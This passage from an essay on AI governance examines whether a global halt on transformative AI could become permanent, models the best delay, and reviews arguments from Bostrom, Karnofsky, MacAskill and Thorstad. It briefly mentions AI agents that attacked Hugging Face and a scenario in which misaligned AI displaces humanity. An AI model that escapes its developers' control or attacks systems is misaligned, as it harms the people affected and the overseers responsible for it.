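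The arrangement also gives each government a veto over restarting development. This seems to divide power well, since no government can restart it alone, but a small state could demand money for its vote, and a dictator who feared what AI might do to the regime could refuse indefinitely. The inspectors would keep their powers for as long as the halt lasted, even if nearly every country wanted to abolish them.

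The main problem is that the halt, though called a pause, would probably work as a permanent ban. If each state were 99% likely to vote for lifting it, and each decided independently, the chance that all 193 would agree would be 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. If each were 95% likely, the chance would be about one in 20,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another and could vote again. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which 44 named states must ratify before it can enter into force, has still not done so.

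Some of the proposed safeguards would not make a halt easier to end. Setting conditions in advance achieves nothing if states can agree that the conditions have been met and still vote to continue the halt. The conditions would have to replace the vote, so that the halt ended automatically once an independent panel certified that they had been met. Dividing oversight among more bodies best protects against abuse of power, but it could make a halt harder to end if each body had a veto.

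If a sunset clause also required unanimous renewal, a single state could end the halt. With each state 99% likely to vote for renewal, the halt would have an 86% chance of lapsing at the first vote, whether or not anyone had made AI safer. A more sensible rule would set a fixed term and let a large majority renew it, provided that majority included the countries most able to build transformative AI. The rule could reasonably favour waiting, since states can correct an unnecessary extension at the next vote but may be unable to undo a disastrous launch. That argument fails if lifting the halt requires unanimity, because one state can block the correction every time.

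MIRI's draft is closer to a two-country version of the unanimity rule, since either the United States or China could presumably block a decision to relax the limits. However, members may leave if they give notice. This right weakens the halt, but it also makes the halt much less likely to become permanent, and governments may refuse to join without it.

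## How the stakes of a pivotal century change the decision

A pivotal period is a time when choices affect the long-run future far more than they do at other times. If transformative AI makes this century such a period, a decision to block it could affect everyone who will ever live. Many people who believe this conclude that society should accept almost any ordinary sacrifice to make AI safer.

### From a vast future to caution

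The argument starts from how large the future could be. Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would support 10²³ people at once. If people could also exist as computer simulations, it might support about 10³⁸ lives a century.

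The arrival of transformative AI may determine whether humanity has a long future and what that future is like, and people alive now can affect how safely AI arrives. So even a small cut in the risk of existential catastrophe would be worth more than the profits, growth or earlier cures that society gives up to get it.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the lower of his figures implies that each second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion lives, a loss he calls "astronomical waste". His reason is that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If civilisation could last a billion years and every year were equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total value, as much as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point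 cut in risk worth more than 10 million years of delay, whereas the longest halt that seems at all likely would last a few decades.

People who cite Bostrom often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay. An encyclopedia entry, *Astronomical waste*, suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes". The distinction is useful here because the loss from delay is a reason to hurry, while the loss from extinction is a reason to be careful.

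Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting possible future people. On a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom puts this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He adds that if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the vast future, a person-affecting view favours reaching that future sooner, because those people have to survive until it arrives.

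*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises hurrying, which is less of a reversal than it looks. The advice rests on a view that leaves out future people, and Bostrom had already discussed that view 23 years earlier. Carlsmith thinks that ignoring future people in this context would be "a morally glaring omission".

### Caution and competition

Someone can accept all of this and still want to build AI as fast as possible. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition to advanced AI could go, from worst to best:

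- *Misaligned AI.* AI systems with aims of their own spread through space, and humans lose their influence or die out.
- *Adversarial technological maturity.* Countries or coalitions control AI systems or digital people that can copy themselves without limit. Each side hurries to expand before the others do, or attacks them to stop them. One person or regime could end up with permanent control of much of the galaxy.
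- *Negotiation and governance.* Countries agree on terms beforehand. They might, for instance, limit how many digital people each country may create and which regions of space it may use.
- *Reflection.* Countries coordinate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out what future they want.

The ranking has exceptions. Karnofsky notes that the second outcome could be worse than the first if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

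The caution frame recommends slowing down, which would help society avoid the two worst outcomes. Under the competition frame, who leads when AI arrives matters most, because the leader may make decisions that last for billions of years. Anyone who fears that an authoritarian government will lead has a reason to speed up AI development in a rival country, and that reason seems stronger the larger the future could be.

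Karnofsky expects people to give competition too much weight. Beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an accident that would hurt everyone, and people tend to be too sure which side is good. Racing is also lucrative, and most people find it easier to fear a rival country than a misaligned AI, which sounds to them like something out of *The Terminator*.

These are good reasons to be suspicious of enthusiasm for a race, but they are not evidence that it doesn't matter who wins. Karnofsky gives both frames serious weight and says he does not know which is more important. The two frames can recommend the same action, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry so that it gains a lead and can then slow down. He thinks much depends on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, who wins hardly matters, because nobody would control the result.

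The size of the future cannot settle the disagreement, because a larger future increases the possible loss on both sides. Whether a halt is worth an added risk of permanent dictatorship depends on how much the halt would change the risks of extinction and dictatorship and on how bad dictatorship would be compared with extinction, not on whether the future holds ten billion people or 10³⁸.

### The size of the future cancels out

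The same thing happens with the question of how long to wait. Waiting another year pays as long as the yearly fall in AI risk exceeds *h*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk of catastrophe at launch and *h* is the background risk. The value of the future does not appear in this rule. If a future that goes well is worth *V*, then a plan to launch after *T* years is worth

*V* × exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*(*T*)).

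Making *V* a thousand times larger makes every launch date a thousand times more valuable, so the best date stays the same.

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the wait could destroy a vast future, though people tend to picture only a reckless AI launch doing so. Carlsmith says that advocates of restraint sometimes talk as though it were worthwhile even when the risk from AI is 1% or less, without asking how fast that risk is falling. They would still need to ask this however large the future is.

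The length of the future does have some effect, because a delay uses up part of it. If civilisation will end *L* years from now whatever people do about AI, waiting pays as long as

yearly fall in *r* > (1 − *r*) × (*h* + 1/(*L* − *T*)).

The table applies this to a starting risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year, with a background risk of 0.1%. For simplicity, it gives no value to the years before the launch.

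| How long civilisation could last | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 years | 23 years |
| 10,000 years | 29 years |
| 1 million years | 30 years |
| 1 billion years | 30 years |

Someone who expects a very long future has reason to want a longer halt than someone who cares only about the next century. Beyond a few thousand years, though, the extra length hardly matters, so someone who expects civilisation to last 10,000 years should want almost the same halt as someone who expects it to last a billion.

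Bostrom found something similar for individuals. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay depends little on whether life after a successful launch is a few times better than life now or 10,000 times better. Once the improvement is large enough, only the chance of living to experience it matters. In the simplest version of his model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, making the later life immeasurably better shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1.

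The stakes do change whose background risk belongs in the rule. Someone who wants to protect the whole future should use civilisation's risk, while someone who wants to prevent the deaths of people alive today should use an individual's. In the example above, using an individual's 0.75% a year instead of civilisation's 0.1% shortens the best delay from 30 years to 10.5. People who care about future generations should usually want a longer halt because civilisation's background risk is lower than an individual's.

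Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes from this difference that leaders who care mainly about their own survival will launch at a higher level of risk than is best for humanity, as will a government that fears a nuclear attack. If the government thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and AI risk is shrinking by 10% a year, then under the rule it should launch once AI risk falls to about 9%, whereas civilisation should wait until the risk is about 1%. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase the danger if it made AI just safe enough for a self-interested leader to launch. This is a reason to give the decision to a body with a duty to later generations, although it would need safeguards against abuse of its power.

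High stakes also justify more effort and expense. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. That is roughly twice what the five largest technology companies have committed to spend in the future, mostly on data centres. If the danger from AI is comparable, a halt that costs trillions could still be worth it. But spending more on a halt is worthwhile only if the halt makes a good future more likely, which high stakes alone do not show.

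### Does a block end the pivotal period or move it?

A successful halt postpones most of the pivotal period but does not make transformative AI any less important. When the halt ends, people have to decide again whether and how to build the technology. The decision to impose the halt is also pivotal, because a bad decision could waste the time gained or do lasting harm.

Delaying the pivotal period could be valuable in itself. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that people get better at improving the future as their knowledge grows. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that women and people of other races had lower moral standing. MacAskill thinks people today still have serious gaps in their knowledge, including how AI and synthetic biology will develop, how well civilisation could recover from a disaster, and how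 to act when unsure what is right. If people in 2040 understand these things better, they may make a better decision about AI, though they may make a worse one if power has become more concentrated by then.

Karnofsky's best outcome takes this much further. He borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "long reflection", a sustained period in which people decide together what they hope for from the future. Ideally, they would reach the fairest available compromise between different outlooks. Karnofsky suggests that advanced technology might help, but admits there are "limitless questions" about how a reflection would work and whether it could reach a fair result.

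A pause of a few years is much more modest. It gives researchers time to make AI safer and leaves the larger questions open. Longer pauses also bring greater losses, as the next table shows.

| Length of the wait | Chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1% a year | At 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 years | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 99% |

Reflecting for centuries would be sensible only if people had first made the world much safer from nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers, and they might need advanced AI to do that. This makes a long reflection hard to use as an argument for a long ban. The reflection may fit better after a careful launch of advanced AI, provided that the AI leaves people free to reflect.

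A permanent ban differs from both because it aims to give up the technology for good. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. If humanity can reach most of its potential only with superintelligence, a ban that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone living under it were comfortable. In 2026 Bostrom warned that a short moratorium might become a "de facto permaban". Carlsmith regards a global pause as a "way-station" to safe AI and thinks losing the main benefits of superintelligence forever could be catastrophic.

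Binder's model gives another reason against permanent refusal. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, civilisation will eventually die out without AI. In the model, launching at some point is therefore better than never launching, however dangerous the AI is, as long as there is some chance of a safe launch. But people could also reduce the background risk in other ways, for example with better defences against pandemics, and would then have much less need to take the risk of launching AI.

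It also matters whether a ban would be permanent. Unlike extinction, a ban can be reversed. By the billion-year reckoning above, a 1,000-year ban would use up only a millionth of the future, so most of its harm would come from the background risk. Stagnation would be as bad as extinction only if no later generation could escape it. Leaving its other downsides aside, a ban that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would be worthwhile if it carried less than a ten-point risk of stagnation as bad as extinction.

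### Doubts about the hinge of history

The case for extreme caution assumes that this century is pivotal. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". MacAskill asks whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live, and he thinks this is quite unlikely. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them.

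MacAskill first considers how likely we are to be among the most influential people ever, before looking at any evidence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. With only a hundred trillion people, the chance is still one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about ten million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and MacAskill describes the arguments about AI as informal.

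MacAskill therefore thinks that anyone who concludes they live at the hinge of history is probably mistaken. People notice present events more easily than they imagine future ones. Those who want more action against extinction, as he does, may also be a little too easily convinced that the danger is high.

MacAskill also gives evidence that our era is unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can influence everyone. Its economy is growing far faster than it can for long, so people are inventing potentially decisive technologies unusually quickly. He thinks this makes it plausible that the most influential people will live within the next few thousand years, but does not show that they will live in this century.

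Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's tiny starting probability assumes humanity will have a vast future. But people who believe in the hinge usually think humanity may soon go extinct. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last, then any one of them has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is about 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's lowest figure.

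This reply greatly weakens MacAskill's first argument, but it is not positive evidence that we live at the hinge of history. Most of the higher probability comes from cases in which humanity dies out soon, where someone alive today has to be among the most influential people because nobody comes later. That does not show that people today could have prevented the extinction. The evidence about AI has become stronger since MacAskill wrote. AI now speeds up AI research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that developers can lose control of capable systems. Both make it more likely that AI will soon be powerful and dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it will determine the course of the next billion years.

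MacAskill's doubts also matter less for a decision about AI than for his own question of whether people who want to do good should spend their money now or invest it. Money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so a donor who expects better opportunities later can wait. A government cannot leave the decision about AI to a later generation without blocking AI in the meantime. If later people will be wiser, that is a reason to pause AI as well as to save money.

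*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) separates the belief that we live at the hinge of history from "strong longtermism", the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects in the very long run. A person can hold either view without the other, and can support a halt while rejecting both. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% would save an expected 800 million of the 8 billion people now alive, about as many as die from all causes in 13 years.

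### Is safety worth an astronomical amount?

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks a different premise. He assumes that the risk of extinction is high and argues that this makes reducing it less valuable, because people who survive this century's dangers will soon face the next century's.

In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The whole future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of human life if the risk is 20% a century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

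Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, so that it falls by *fr*. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, which includes the century itself and the chance of later ones. Multiplying the two gives a gain of

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whatever the starting level, so a fall from 20% to 10% is worth as much as a fall from 2% to 1%. That is a large benefit, but not an astronomical one. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth would be worth only about five ninths of a century if the risk started at 20%. Thorstad also considers a future in which each century is better than the last. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries, still far below Bostrom's figures.

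Reducing the risk is astronomically valuable again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, perhaps because safe superintelligence protects people from everything else. Surviving this century is then worth a thousand centuries, so halving this century's risk is worth 100 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad calls the belief that risk will drop like this the "time of perils hypothesis" and thinks the evidence for it is poor.

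The argument that high stakes justify caution therefore depends on being pessimistic about this century and optimistic about later ones. That combination may be more reasonable for AI than for most dangers, since people might have to survive the launch of superintelligence only once. Carlsmith thinks superintelligence could eventually make civilisation much more secure. Settling other planets would probably help less than many people hope because, as MacAskill points out, a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone in two planetary systems almost as easily as in one.

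*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the long-run risk might be much lower than people assume. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a commonly used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Even uncertainty about the figure makes the expected future longer. At 0.1% a year, civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it lasts 10,000. Someone who finds the two figures equally likely should expect 5,500 years. That is the average for a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

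According to a summary of his paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad also argues that the leading models leave out morally important factors and so exaggerate the value of reducing risk. If he is right, Bostrom's figure of 10 million years of delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is much too high. But a government deciding whether to impose a halt doesn't need a figure nearly that large. In Thorstad's example where fighting poverty may do more good than reducing existential risk, the action reduces the risk by one trillionth. A successful halt might reduce it by several percentage points, which would be a huge benefit even in his simplest model.

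### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Bostrom wrote that even "the slightest effect" on the chance of a vast future outweighs any effect on when it arrives. Taken literally, this means a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a future with 10²³ people is better than saving a billion lives for certain, because it saves 100 billion in expectation. Many philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism and think something has gone wrong in it. MacAskill says nobody yet has a good theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous gains.

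Under fanaticism, a minute chance of an enormous gain or loss outweighs every ordinary benefit. A defender of extreme measures against AI could use this principle to justify almost anything, including a police state. An opponent could use it just as easily against any halt, because any halt has some minute chance of leading to eternal tyranny or permanent stagnation. Once both sides argue this way, the decision depends on comparing probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

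The case for caution about AI does not depend on such numbers. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two thirds of it from misaligned AI. These are rough judgements, but the probabilities are not tiny. If the main reason for a policy is a chance that nobody can distinguish from zero, a government should set that reason aside and base its decision on the larger risks.

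### An attempt that might backfire

A real attempt to block AI might fail, or even increase the danger. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% if nobody tries or if an attempt fails without backfiring, 10% if an attempt succeeds, and 25% if it backfires, perhaps because the careful developers stop and the reckless ones catch up.

If *s* is the chance of success and *b* is the chance of backfire, the attempt changes the expected risk by

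5*b* − 10*s*

percentage points. Trying therefore pays as long as backfire is less than twice as likely as success. With a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance of backfire, the expected risk falls from 20% to 19.5%. With a 10% chance of success and the same chance of backfire, it rises to 20.5%.

An attempt can thus be worth making even if it is more likely to do harm than good, because the good would be larger than the harm. Carlsmith similarly says that advocates should consider the expected value of more effort, not the overall probability of success. He thinks effective restraint is likely enough to deserve serious work, but that advocates should be ready to change their minds about particular forms of it.

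The calculation so far leaves out the downsides of delay. The table assumes that a successful halt lasts five years and adds the background risk during that time.

| Background risk per year | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch if the halt succeeds | Gain over 80% | Trying pays if backfire is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (civilisation) | 89.6% | 9.6 points | 1.9 times as likely as success |
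| 0.75% (individual, Carlsmith) | 86.7% | 6.7 points | 1.3 times as likely as success |
| 2.5% (individual, Bostrom) | 79.4% | None | Never |

Someone who wants to protect the long-run future can therefore accept a greater chance of backfire than someone who wants people now alive to survive. Even a successful halt would slightly reduce an individual's chance of survival, based on Bostrom's figure. The acceptable chance of backfire also depends on how bad a backfire would be. If it raised the risk to 40% instead of 25%, then even ignoring the harm from delay, attempting a halt would be worthwhile only if backfire were less than half as likely as success.

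A vast future increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, but it doesn't change these limits. In Bostrom's terms, the half-point improvement in the first example is worth more than five million years of delay, and the half-point deterioration in the second does as much harm as that improvement does good. High stakes are therefore a reason to design a restriction carefully before trying to pass it.

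Sometimes the better design is the one less likely to succeed. A domestic halt that takes effect only after rival countries adopt an equivalent one might never begin, but it avoids the danger of stopping alone. In the first example, it would be worth lowering the chance of success from 20% to 10% if this reduced the chance of backfire from 30% to less than 10%.
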